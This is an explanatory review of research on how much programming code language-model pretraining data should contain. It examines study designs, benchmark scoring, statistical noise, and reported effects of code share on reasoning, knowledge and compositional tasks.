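# How much code should language-model pretraining data contain? The evidence on code shares and natural-language reasoning

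## What a code share is and why there might be a best one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of what they know in a first phase called pretraining. A developer gathers a very large set of documents, cuts them into tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The documents typically include web pages, books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and computer programs, and the developer decides how many tokens to draw from each source. The sources and their proportions are called the data mixture.

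The code share, m, is the fraction of pretraining tokens that come from data classed as code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens, 50 billion of them code, has a code share of 25%. General-purpose models typically have a share between 10% and 30%, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Developers include code partly because people want models that can write programs. They also include it when training models not intended for programming, because many of them believe that it improves reasoning in ordinary language. For example, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot conjectured in 2022 that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model series, got some of its reasoning ability from code.

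Training on code might plausibly help a language model on tasks that have nothing to do with programming. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, give three reasons: source code obeys a strict syntax, programmers and their tools have checked much of it for errors, and the same names and functions recur in it in new combinations. If code does help, a developer still has to decide how much to include, because training costs money and every token of code takes the place of a token of something else. Published estimates of the best share run from about 8% to about 50%.

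### What counts as code

Some of that spread arises because studies define "code" differently. One example is a thread on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange in which someone asks why a Python function fails and someone else explains the bug. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, treat such threads as "code-adjacent" data, along with notebooks (documents that mix runnable code with commentary) and the change records that programmers write on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues put them in a separate class for mixed code and language. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, count Stack Exchange as curated knowledge, next to Wikipedia and scientific papers. So the same thread could raise the code share in one study and lower it in another.

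Markup, the languages that format documents, causes a bigger problem because there is so much of it. Aryabumi and colleagues include Markdown, HTML and CSS among their code sources, and Markdown makes up 54% of the documents in their markup collection. A Markdown file is often mostly prose. Zhao and colleagues object that markup pages contain a good deal of ordinary knowledge, so a benefit that earlier work credited to code may come from the text in those pages. They use a much narrower definition, counting a file as code only if it is a standalone program and more than 60% of it is still code after they remove comments and boilerplate.

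Petty and colleagues fall between the two. They use GitHub files with the comments left in as code and a cleaned web crawl as text. Their definition of m assumes that the text contains no code, which they admit is probably not quite true. They suspect that comments next to the functions they describe may be an important part of why code helps.

"25% code" can mean 25% bare functions, or 25% functions, notebooks, web pages and forum answers combined. Comparing two estimates requires first checking how each defines code.

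### Two ways to vary the share

Researchers measuring the effect of m have to decide what happens to the text as they add code. Petty and colleagues tested both obvious options, starting from 132 billion tokens of text.

In a fixed-budget design, total training tokens stay constant at N_total, so adding code means removing text. At a code share of m, the model trains on m × N_total tokens of code and (1 − m) × N_total tokens of text. With 132 billion total tokens and m = 25%, that is 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of text.

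In an added-code design, the amount of text stays constant and code goes on top. The total then has to grow:

N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

With 132 billion tokens of text and m = 25%, the total is 132 / 0.75 = 176 billion tokens, of which 44 billion are code. (Adding 33 billion, a quarter of the text, would give a share of only 20%, because the share is a fraction of the enlarged total.)

| Code share | Fixed budget: text + code = total (billions of tokens) | Added code: text + code = total (billions of tokens) |
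|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 + 0 = 132 | 132 + 0 = 132 |
| 25% | 99 + 33 = 132 | 132 + 44 = 176 |
| 50% | 66 + 66 = 132 | 132 + 132 = 264 |

When code is added to a fixed base, the total number of tokens grows without limit as the code share m approaches 100%. A share of 90% would take 1,320 billion tokens, ten times the base, so Petty and colleagues stopped at 50% in that design but went up to 90% in the other.

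The fixed-budget design suits a developer who has a set amount of computing and wants to use it well. Its weakness is at high code shares, where the model has seen so little ordinary language that it may do badly on any test posed in words. The added-code design better fits a developer who has used all the good text available and is considering training for longer on code. Its weakness is that the model with code has also had more training, a third more at m = 25%. To separate the two effects, Petty and colleagues trained a text-only baseline for each total. For example, the model trained on 132 billion tokens of text and 44 billion of code has a counterpart trained on 176 billion tokens of text. This is again a fixed-budget comparison, but with a larger budget.

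A fixed-budget result also depends on which data the code replaces. When Zhao and colleagues removed code from their mixture, they scaled up all the other sources in proportion. Fan and colleagues varied the code share from 25% to 45%, but they also cut web text from 65% to 25% and raised curated material from 10% to 30%. Any of these three changes could explain a difference in scores across their mixtures.

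### Why the best share may lie between the extremes

An invented formula makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that a model's score under a fixed budget is

score = A√(1 − m) + B√m

where A is the value of text for whatever the score measures and B is the value of code. The square roots stand for diminishing returns: the first billion tokens of either kind help more than the hundredth. No one has fitted this formula to real models, and its numbers carry no information about them. It only shows what follows if text and code are both useful and both subject to diminishing returns.

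To find the best share, set the derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives B√(1 − m) = A√m, and squaring both sides gives

best m = B² / (A² + B²)

With A = 2 and B = 1, so that text is worth twice as much as code, the best code share is 20%. Some code is still better than none because the first tokens of code add much more than the last tokens of text. If B is zero, the best share is zero, which is roughly what we would expect for a test of recalled facts.

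The peak is also very flat, as is normal for a smooth curve. The score is 2.236 at a 20% code share, and it is only 1.0% lower at 10% (2.214) and 0.7% lower at 30% (2.221). Using no code lowers it by about 11%. An experiment can therefore show fairly easily that some code is better than none, but locating the peak takes very precise measurement.

The best code share depends on how the score weights different tests. If coding tests count for more, so that B rises from 1 to 1.5, the best share becomes 2.25 / 6.25, or 36%. Two careful studies of the same data and model could therefore report 20% and 36% and both be right.

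In the added-code design, the formula has no peak. The text term stays fixed while the code term keeps growing, so under the formula more code is always better. If scores fell as code increased in an added-code experiment, that would be evidence that the formula leaves out some harm code does beyond displacing text.

### The tests

Most studies sort their tests, or benchmarks, into a few groups. Natural-language reasoning benchmarks are posed in ordinary language and do not require writing code. HellaSwag consists of short descriptions with several candidate endings, WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and ARC is a set of grade-school science questions. World-knowledge benchmarks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions test recall of facts. Coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP require the model to write a short function that passes automatic checks.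 Mathematics benchmarks range from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH). Aryabumi and colleagues also gave their models 200 open-ended prompts and had another language model pick the better of two answers, which gives a win rate.

Papers group benchmarks differently, so a finding that code "helps reasoning" depends on which benchmarks the paper counts as reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues average eleven benchmarks into one reasoning score, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the easier half of ARC. Fan and colleagues classify HellaSwag and WinoGrande as commonsense and ARC as science. Zhao and colleagues describe MBPP as a test of code reasoning and discuss it together with HellaSwag, while Aryabumi and colleagues use it as a coding test.

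Reasoning benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and a freshly pretrained model is not much good at answering questions on request, since it has only learned to continue text. Evaluators therefore work from its probabilities. They give the model the question x, take each candidate answer in turn, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write this score for answer i as

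ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(token j of answer i | x, the earlier tokens of answer i)

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

This rule penalizes longer answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. For example, a two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 has a raw log-probability of −2.8, while a five-token answer whose tokens all have probability 0.5 has −3.5, so the short answer scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.4 and −0.7, and the long answer scores higher. Evaluators often apply a length correction like this. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) corrects per token, and Qian and colleagues correct per character.

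The format also matters. In the cloze format just described, the model scores each answer text without seeing the others. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the answers and the model scores only the letters A, B, C and D. Qian and colleagues found that the cloze format gives a clearer signal for small models, while the lettered format becomes competitive as models grow. They also evaluated six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which differed only in their training text, under two reasonable setups with different formats, length corrections and averaging methods. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be an exact reversal. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, calls a score on ARC "generally uninterpretable" without these details. Most studies of the code share also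 compare small models trained on different data mixtures.

Small tests also make it hard to detect differences between models near the flat peak. A 1% loss there, on a test where the model scores around 50%, is half a percentage point. The version of HellaSwag that Fan and colleagues used has 10,042 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. The standard error is about 1.5 points on the harder half of ARC, with 1,172 questions, and almost 7 on CommitmentBank, with 56. Separating two models half a point apart at two standard errors would take about 80,000 questions if their errors were independent. All twenty benchmarks in that study have about 87,000 questions combined, nearly half of them from a single paraphrase test. Some of the noise cancels because both models answer the same questions. But training adds randomness too, and Petty and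 colleagues trained every mixture from five random starting points.

### How studies report results

Even with the same data and the same tests, two papers may be hard to compare because they express the effect of code differently.

Aryabumi and colleagues mostly report relative change, a difference expressed as a percentage of the baseline score. Their preferred recipe improved natural-language reasoning by 8.2%, world knowledge by 4.2% and coding by a factor of 12. The raw averages behind those figures look rather different:

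| Test group | Text-only baseline | Recipe with code | Percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language reasoning | 49.0 | 53.0 | +4.0 | +8.2% |
| World knowledge | 9.5 | 9.9 | +0.4 | +4.2% |
| Coding | 0.4 | 4.8 | +4.4 | 12 times |

The gain in world knowledge is about half the gain in reasoning in relative terms, but only a tenth of it in percentage points. The twelvefold gain in coding is about as large in percentage points as the 8.2% gain in reasoning, because the baseline could barely code. Relative changes are largest where the starting score is lowest, so comparing them across test groups without the raw scores is misleading.

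Other studies report loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss is better. Code is more predictable than web text, and Zhao and colleagues note that models often reach a lower loss on it. So a mixture with more code can look better just because more of it is easy to predict. If a model had a loss of 2.4 on text and 1.2 on code (invented figures), going from no code to half code would lower the average to 1.8 even if the model had improved at neither. Comparing losses is fair only when all the models are tested on the same held-out documents, and even then loss does not directly measure performance on a reasoning test.

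Petty and colleagues fit a straight line through the scores at different code shares and report its slope. On one test of turning sentences into logical formulas, the slope was 0.147, which means that the line rises by 14.7 percentage points as the code share goes from 0% to 100%, or by about 3.7 points for each extra 25 percentage points of code. A straight line cannot show a peak in the middle. On arithmetic under a fixed budget, their models improved up to a code share of 40% to 50% and then tended to get worse, but the fitted slope was still positive. The slope can also mislead in the other direction. With A = 2 and B = 1 in the toy formula, a line fitted to shares from 0% to 90% slopes downward, and a reader who had only the slope would wrongly conclude that the best amount of code is none.

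Fan and colleagues report correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely points follow a straight line. For their 1-billion-parameter models, trained on 25%, 35% or 45% code, the correlation between code share and commonsense accuracy after pretraining was −0.98. Accuracy therefore fell almost in a straight line as the code share rose, but the correlation doesn't show how far it fell. Scores of 50.0, 49.9 and 49.8 at those three shares would have a correlation of −1, and so would scores of 50, 40 and 30. There was no text-only baseline, so the correlation also doesn't show whether 25% code is better than none.

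A reader can convert one of these forms into another only with the raw score at every share.

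## A fixed-budget sweep and the 25 percent estimate

The most cited estimate of the best code share, 25%, comes from an experiment with six small models. Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere and its research lab released it in August 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Later work has built on the figure, including *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which presents its range of 15% to 25% as a refinement of it.

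Each of the six models had 470 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of those tokens, and the rest were text. Because the total was fixed, the model with 25% code trained on 50 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with none.

### The corpora and the tests

The text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens drawn from web crawls, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Exchange. Aryabumi and colleagues removed everything from GitHub and Stack Exchange, which left 503 billion tokens. Some of the remaining web pages, such as programming tutorials, contain code, so the "0% code" model was probably trained on a little code.

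Even a small amount of code might matter. An earlier study, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), replaced part of each of two web corpora with Python. With C4, which had already been stripped of code, the Python led to large gains on bAbI, a test of keeping track of changing situations. The gains were less clear with OSCAR, which the study attributes to the code OSCAR already contains.

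Aryabumi and colleagues took their code from The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed files from GitHub. They kept the 25 most common programming languages and filtered out files that looked like raw data or machine output, such as those with more than 1,000 decimal numbers or with "generated by" near the top. That left 139 billion tokens. Java and JavaScript each account for about 15% of the documents and Python for just under 10%, although both coding benchmarks test Python.

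The 139 billion tokens of code are enough for the models with 25% and 50% code, but a 75% share takes 150 billion and a 100% share takes 200 billion. The models with 75% and 100% code must have trained on some files more than once or on something else as well, perhaps the 180 billion tokens of markup that the team had prepared separately. The paper doesn't specify which. Repetition would probably do little harm, because it amounts to at most 1.4 passes over the code, and Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cite evidence that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh data. Markup would matter more, because much of it is prose.

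The reasoning score is the average accuracy on eleven benchmarks. The last column below gives the score expected from guessing on the usual version of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 50% |
| PIQA | Pick the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 50% |
| SciQ | Answer a school science question | 25% |
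| SocialIQA | Judge what people in a social situation will do or feel | 33% |
| QuAC | Answer questions in a conversation about a passage | n/a |
| CommitmentBank | Decide whether a speaker accepts a clause as true | 33% |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 50% |
| StoryCloze | Pick the right ending for a short story | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the right continuation of a description | 25% |
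| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 50% |
| ARC-Easy | Answer an easier grade-school science question | 25% |

Guessing would score about 39% on average, excluding QuAC, which is not normally multiple-choice. A text-only model of this size scored 49.0 after 400 billion tokens, only about ten points higher. A difference of one or two points between mixtures is therefore larger than it looks, since it is roughly 10 to 20 percent of that margin.

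The comparison may not include all eleven benchmarks. Because models this small fail some tests completely, Aryabumi and colleagues compared only benchmarks on which every model scored above random guessing. They don't list the ones they dropped or define how far above random a score had to be.

The rule is reasonable, since a test on which every model scores at chance adds only noise. But it also drops a test when only the worst model scores at chance. If the model trained only on code scores at chance on HellaSwag while the others do well, HellaSwag is dropped for all six models, and the damage from too much code looks smaller than it was.

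### What the six models scored

The percentages below are relative changes from the text-only model. The paper's text gives no exact figures for the models with 50% and 90% code.

| Code share | Text + code (billions of tokens) | Natural-language reasoning | World knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 + 0 | baseline | baseline | 0 |
| 25% | 150 + 50 | +3.4% | −3.4% | 1× |
| 50% | 100 + 100 | roughly maintained | lower | higher |
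| 75% | 50 + 150 | roughly maintained | −31% | higher |
| 90% | 20 + 180 | falling | lower | higher |
| 100% | 0 + 200 | −18.3% | −86% | 2.6× |

Natural-language reasoning was best when code made up 25% of the pretraining data. It stayed about level up to 75%, then fell quickly. The drop is unsurprising because a dataset of only code contains almost no ordinary language apart from comments.

If we take the 49.0 above as a rough baseline, the 3.4% gain is about 1.7 percentage points and the 18.3% drop is about 9. That would put the code-only model at about 40, close to the score expected from guessing.

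World knowledge had no peak. Every increase in code lowered it.

Coding scores can't have risen almost linearly over the whole range, although the paper describes the rise that way. A score rising in a straight line from zero would be four times as high at 100% code as at 25%, but the actual ratio was 2.6. The first 25 points of code share raised the score more than any later 25. The square-root curve in the toy formula would give a ratio of 2, so returns diminished less here than in that formula.

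The ICLR paper gives 25% as the best code share for reasoning. The 2024 preprint also has a summary box that gives 25% as the best share for the average of reasoning and world knowledge.

The second version depends on how one takes the average. In raw points, 25% code raises reasoning by about 1.7 and lowers knowledge by about 0.3, so the average rises by 0.7. In relative terms, reasoning gains 3.4% and knowledge loses 3.4%, so 25% code ties with none. The raw average rises because reasoning scores are about five times as large as knowledge scores. But it would fall with a much larger share of code. Even if reasoning were as good at 75% code as at 25%, the raw average would be about 28.6, below the text-only model's 29.2.

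### How precisely the sweep locates the peak

The sweep includes no code shares between 0% and 25%. If reasoning performance rises to a single peak and then falls as the code share increases, and the 25% model is the best of the six, the peak could be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

The published numbers are compatible with quite different peaks. To see this, add a constant to the toy formula, for the part of the score that doesn't depend on the mixture:

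score = C + A√(1 − m) + B√m

With the text-only score set to 1, the reported scores at 0%, 25% and 100% code are 1, 1.034 and 0.817, which give C = 0.657, A = 0.343 and B = 0.160. The resulting curve peaks at a code share of 18%. Its gain over text alone is 3.3% at 10% code and 3.4% at 25%, a difference too small for an experiment of this kind to detect.

The curve is flawed because it falls below the text-only score by 75% code, where the real models' scores held up. If the gain at 50% code were instead 3.0%, an invented figure that fits the description "maintained", a parabola through the scores at 0%, 25% and 50% would peak at 35% code. We can't tell from the sweep which of these curves is closer to the truth.

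Noise also makes the estimate less certain. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model at each share and report no repeat runs or error bars for the sweep, probably because of the compute required. Each run took 4,736 chip-hours on Google's TPUs, so the six models took about 28,000, and five random seeds per share would have taken about 142,000.

The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so a few questions on a small test can also move it a lot. For example, if luck gave the 25% model five more right answers than the text-only model on CommitmentBank's 56 questions, its average would rise by 0.8 points, about half of the 1.7-point gain.

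The paper's other results allow a rough check, and they don't fit the sweep very well. Another table includes a model of the same size, also trained on 200 billion tokens with 50% code, that scored 52.0 on reasoning. If 25% was the best share and beat text-only by 3.4%, the sweep's text-only model must have scored at least 52.0 / 1.034 = 50.3. But the text-only model trained for twice as long scored 49.0. More training on text could have made the model worse, though that would be odd. More likely, the two averages cover different benchmarks, or scores vary by a point or more between runs, in which case the noise is nearly as large as the effect.

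The same table has a comparison at 400 billion tokens, where the model with 50% code scored 51.8 and the text-only model 49.0. This gain of 5.7% (the paper's text gives 3.2%, which doesn't match the scores) is larger than the gain from 25% code in the sweep. The paper ends by recommending "a balanced mixture of code and text" for pretraining from scratch, and elsewhere it uses "balanced" to mean half and half, so 25% doesn't seem to have been a firm recommendation.

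None of this makes it likely that code was useless. The 400-billion-token comparison also favors code, and reasoning performance held up even when three quarters of the tokens were code. The sweep is decent evidence that a small model can give up a lot of text without losing reasoning ability, and weaker evidence that some code is better than none. It provides very little evidence that 25% code is better than 10% or 40%.

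(The 8.2% gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different experiment, in which the code share changed partway through training. It isn't the gain from 25% code.)

The team ran the sweep only at 470 million parameters and used its 2.8-billion-parameter models to repeat other comparisons. In the preprint's limitations section, the team says it believes the findings should hold for larger models and token budgets. The ICLR version omits that sentence.

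One reason for doubt is that these models had an unusually large amount of data for their size, about 426 tokens per parameter. The half-code model scored 52.0 after 200 billion tokens and 51.8 after 400 billion, so additional data was doing very little for reasoning by then. If doubling the data adds nothing, then removing some of the text should also do little harm, which would help explain why the curve is so flat. A larger model on the same budget would probably still be learning a lot from each billion tokens of text, so replacing text with code would hurt it more.

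### Finer grids and smaller shares

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tests a finer grid of code shares, from 0% to 90% Python in steps of ten points. Its models had 2.8 billion and 4.2 billion parameters, and at the larger size the researchers trained five models per share with different random seeds. They found that up to 50% Python did no harm on any of their natural-language tasks. This agrees with the plateau in the Cohere sweep, and these models were six to nine times as large.

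The detailed scores are a reason for some caution. On the first round of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the average score at 4.2 billion parameters was −1.0 with no Python, 0.5 at 20%, −1.5 at 40% and −1.4 at 90%. Zero on this normalized scale apparently means guessing, so these models had barely learned the task, and code could not have made them much worse at it.

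Still, the seeds give a sense of the noise between runs. The standard errors on the two ANLI rounds range from 0.3 to 1.2 points, which implies that individual runs typically vary by about 0.7 to 2.7 points. Averaging over eleven benchmarks would cancel much of this variation, though probably not all. For comparison, the gain from 25% code in the Cohere sweep was about 1.7 points.

Stern and colleagues tested code shares well below 25%. They fixed the total computation and used 0%, 1% or 5% of it to train on GitHub code before switching to web text. They repeated this at three compute budgets and searched for the best model size at each, which ranged from about 180 million to 560 million parameters. Training on code first never gave a lower loss on held-out web text than training on web text alone. Downstream test scores mostly showed the same pattern, with some exceptions at the smallest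 budget.

This result counts against using a small amount of code at the start of training, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing in 5% or 10% code throughout. All the code came at the start, and the models progressively lost what they had learned in the early phase once ordinary text began. When the early-phase data was spread throughout training instead, the models kept those skills but didn't get significantly better at predicting ordinary text, though loss on web text is a poor measure of reasoning.

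Hugging Face made the comparison most relevant to the gap in the Cohere sweep, between code shares of 10% and 25%, while developing a model with 3 billion parameters. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post that summarizes the team's account, performance on English benchmarks dropped badly at 25%. The post gives no figures for the drop, and the comparison had no text-only baseline, so we can't tell whether 10% code was better than none.

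Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports mixture tests on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 50 to 100 billion tokens, or roughly 17 to 33 tokens per parameter, compared with 426 in the Cohere sweep. A model trained on so little data for its size should lose more when code displaces text, and its best code share should be lower. Hugging Face settled on 12% code for the first and longest stage of training.

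## Replacing text with code compared with adding code to text

In the sweeps above, a score could fall because the model was trained on more code or because it was trained on less text. Petty and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by running the fixed-budget and added-code designs with the same model size, data sources and tests.

The models have 374 million parameters. When code replaced text, it made up as much as 90% of a fixed 132 billion tokens. When code was added to 132 billion tokens of text, it made up as much as 50% of the total. The researchers trained text-only controls of equal length and used five seeds per condition. They shuffled code and text together, so the models saw both throughout training. They estimate that repeating the pretraining would take about 750 TPU-days.

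Like the models in the Cohere sweep, these were trained on a lot of data for their size, with 353 tokens per parameter in the fixed-budget design and up to 706 in the other.

### Tests of recombination

Petty and colleagues were mainly interested in compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who has seen "hedgehog" only as the object of a sentence can still understand a sentence with "hedgehog" as its subject. Programs might teach this skill because they reuse names and functions.

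They used three datasets:

| Test | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | A hedgehog ate the cake. | *cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1), joined by another AND to eat.theme(x2, x4) |
| COGS-vf | A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed. | eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed)) |
| English Passivization | our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra. | her walrus above some zebra was admired by our vultures. |

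In COGS, the model turns a sentence into a logical formula. In the formula, numbers are word positions, "agent" is whoever acts, "theme" is whatever the agent acts on, and the star stands for "the". COGS-vf is the same task in a simpler notation. In English Passivization, the input and output are both ordinary English.

The team trained each pretrained model for another 10,000 steps on examples of the task, then tested it on combinations missing from those examples. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. COGS and COGS-vf test two kinds of new combinations. Lexical cases put a known word in a new role, like the hedgehog above. Structural cases put a known phrase in a new place, such as attaching "on the mat" to the subject when the training examples only attached such phrases to objects.

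Structural cases are much harder than lexical ones. In earlier work, models of about this size got roughly 90% of the lexical cases in COGS right and almost none of the structural ones. On COGS-vf, they got more than 95% of the lexical cases right and about 10% of the structural ones. Only the structural cases in COGS-vf therefore left room for improvement without being too hard to show it.

The table gives the slopes of the fitted lines, for a change in code share from 0% to 100%. For the control column, the team lengthened training by the same amounts as in the added-code design but used only text.

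| Test | Fixed budget | Added code | Text-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, lexical | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| COGS, structural | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| COGS-vf, lexical | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| COGS-vf, structural | 0.147 | 0.165 | −0.048 |
| English Passivization | −0.416 | −0.263 | −0.193 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | 0.121 | 0.397 | not given |
| Common Morpheme | −0.093 | −0.049 | not given |
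| General Knowledge | −0.084 | −0.097 | not given |
| Fantasy Reasoning | −0.047 | −0.062 | not given |
| Implicatures | −0.013 | 0.006 | not given |

The structural COGS-vf result is the best evidence in the study that models learn something from code that they don't learn from more text. When code is added to reach a 50% share, the fitted line gives 24% accuracy, compared with 15% for the control, which trained just as long on text alone. Code also helped when it replaced text. On the lexical cases, the added-code slopes are almost the same as the control slopes, so longer training explains most of that gain.

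### Whether code only made the output tidier

COGS and COGS-vf require output that looks like code, and earlier work had found that language models often fail these tests by writing malformed formulas. A model trained on many programs might therefore score higher simply because it is better at closing brackets. To check, Petty and colleagues measured how often the parentheses in the models' outputs balanced.

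On structural COGS-vf cases with a fixed budget, about 65% of outputs had balanced parentheses at 0% code, and the fitted line falls slightly as code increases (a slope of −0.033). Accuracy rose over the same range. Every correct answer has balanced parentheses, so dividing the accuracy line by the balanced-parentheses line gives the fraction of balanced outputs that were correct. That fraction rose from about 28% with no code to about 51% at 90% code, an increase that better bracket-matching can't explain.

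The evidence from the added-code design is less clear. Parenthesis balance improved slightly with code (0.049) and worsened in the text-only controls (−0.132), so better-formed output may explain some of the advantage over the controls. The check is also crude, because a formula with balanced parentheses can still be malformed in other ways, such as a missing equals sign, and code could plausibly help with those too. Still, the most natural interpretation is the one the team prefers, that code helped the models work out who did what to whom in unfamiliar sentences.

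But this is a rather narrow kind of reasoning. In English Passivization, which also tests new combinations but requires an English sentence as output, accuracy fell steeply as code replaced text.

### Arithmetic and the limits of a straight line

The multiple-choice arithmetic questions come from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, and use numbers of one to five digits. One example is 68824 times 42716, and the choices are five numbers, "banana" and "house". Only three of the numbers have the right length, so a model could do fairly well without multiplying.

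When code replaced text in a fixed amount of training data, arithmetic scores peaked at 40% to 50% code, and both the rise and the fall were steeper for longer numbers. When code was added to the text instead, scores rose with the code share, but the shares stopped at 50%, so this design couldn't have shown a peak beyond that. It is also hard to tell how much of the rise came from code, because the models with half code had trained for twice as long and the paper gives no text-only slopes for arithmetic.

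The slope of a straight line can't locate such a peak. What it does measure is easiest to see with a parabola. Suppose the true curve is

score = s − c(m − p)²

with its peak at a code share of p. If we fit a line to evenly spaced shares from 0 to R, its slope is

2c(p − R/2)

The slope is positive if the peak is in the upper half of the range tested and negative if it is in the lower half. The midpoint is 45% for the fixed-budget shares, which run to 90%, and 25% for the added-code shares, which run to 50%. A task whose true peak was at 35% in both designs would have a negative slope in the fixed-budget design and a positive one in the added-code design.

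Measured arithmetic performance peaks at close to 45% code, which helps explain why the slope for five-digit numbers is so much smaller in the fixed-budget design than in the added-code design. The two designs use identical data at 0% code, so their fitted lines should start at the same value. Instead, the lines start at 25% and 19% for five-digit arithmetic, and at 89% and 78% for English Passivization.

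The paper also reports R², the fraction of the variation in scores that a line explains, but its column probably holds the unexplained fraction instead. It gives 1.000 for a line with a slope of 0.000, and 0.925 for the fixed-budget line through the five-digit arithmetic scores, which rise and then fall. A straight line can't explain much of the variation in either case. If the column does hold the unexplained fraction, the line explains about 8% of the variation in five-digit arithmetic and about 59% on structural COGS-vf cases.

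### Tasks that got worse

Petty and colleagues highlight four BigBench tasks on which code hurt performance in both designs. In Common Morpheme, the model must identify what a group of words has in common (for "pyre", "antipyretic" and similar words, the answer is "fire"). General Knowledge contains questions like how many legs a horse has. Fantasy Reasoning consists of logic puzzles about invented situations, and Implicatures tests whether the model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no.

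The evidence for the four tasks is uneven. The models scored about 52% on Implicatures, where guessing gives 50%, so they had no skill for code to reduce. The added-code slope there is slightly positive. General Knowledge is the clearest case. With a fixed budget, the line falls from about 25% to 17% at a 90% code share, and 17% is what guessing would give on questions with six options, like the horse question.

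General Knowledge scores also fell when code was added without removing any text. If the R² column is inverted, the fitted line for that task explains about 24% of the variation, which is unlikely to be chance with roughly 30 runs. The added-code lines for Common Morpheme, Fantasy Reasoning and English Passivization each explain less than 5%, so their slopes could easily be noise. The study therefore provides good evidence that code can harm factual recall even when the amount of text stays the same, but little evidence that it harms language skills under the same conditions.

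Petty and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from language making up a smaller share of the training data. It's also possible that a 374-million-parameter model can store only so many facts and that code uses some of that capacity. In that case the harm should shrink in larger models, but this experiment tested only one model size.

### The average effect on BigBench

Picking out individual tasks can't show whether code helps in general. For that, Petty and colleagues used a permutation test, which works as follows:

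1. Fit a line of score against code share for every BigBench task, leaving out the tasks that test coding. This gives the observed slopes.
2. Shuffle the code shares within each task and fit the lines again. Shuffling destroys any real relationship, so these slopes show what noise alone produces.
3. Compare the two sets of slopes on several statistics, such as the mean and the variance.
4. Pool the two sets, split them at random 10,000 times, and count how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value.

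For multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-budget design, the results were:

| Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.0002 |
| Upper quartile | 0.006 |
| Lower quartile | 0.74 |
| Skew | 0.21 |

The slopes varied more than noise would produce, and their upper quartile also differed, but their mean did not differ significantly. Yet the conclusion in the discussion section is that code "tends to improve performance on BigBench tasks at a statistically-significant level" and that training on code is helpful on balance.

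The numbers don't support that conclusion. A larger variance only means that the code share matters for some tasks, and it would be just as large if every effect were harmful. The mean measures whether code helps on average, and its p-value of 0.10 is suggestive at best. The upper quartile moved while the lower quartile didn't, which is some evidence of benefit because noticeable gains seem to have been more common than noticeable losses. But the team ran six such tests in each of four conditions, and a strict threshold for 24 tests would be about 0.002. The variance result passes that threshold, but the upper quartile result doesn't.

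Code substantially improved performance on some tasks and hurt it on others, with no demonstrated gain on average. This is weak support for the team's suggestion that a chatbot should train on more code than popular text collections contain. The tasks that clearly improved were arithmetic and turning sentences into formulas, while a typical chatbot user is more likely to ask everyday questions. The team acknowledges that they gave every task equal weight.

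### Python in place of web text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* examines what to do when text runs out. Its mixtures of text and Python had a fixed total of 84 billion tokens for models with 4.2 billion parameters and 55 billion tokens for models with 2.8 billion. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, far less than Petty and colleagues used, so losing text should have harmed these models more.

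The study covers 19 tasks, each with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. It rescales scores so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows scores for the 4.2-billion-parameter models, averaged over five seeds. The first column of scores averages the nine tasks that the Cohere sweep also used, so it is easier to compare with the sweep's 25% estimate.

| Python share | Nine tasks shared with the Cohere sweep | HellaSwag | All tasks except bAbI | bAbI |
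|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2 | 27.8 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 42.9 | 29.4 | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 25.7 | 22.5 | 13.8 |
| 30% | 41.2 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 15.8 |
| 40% | 41.8 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 17.4 |
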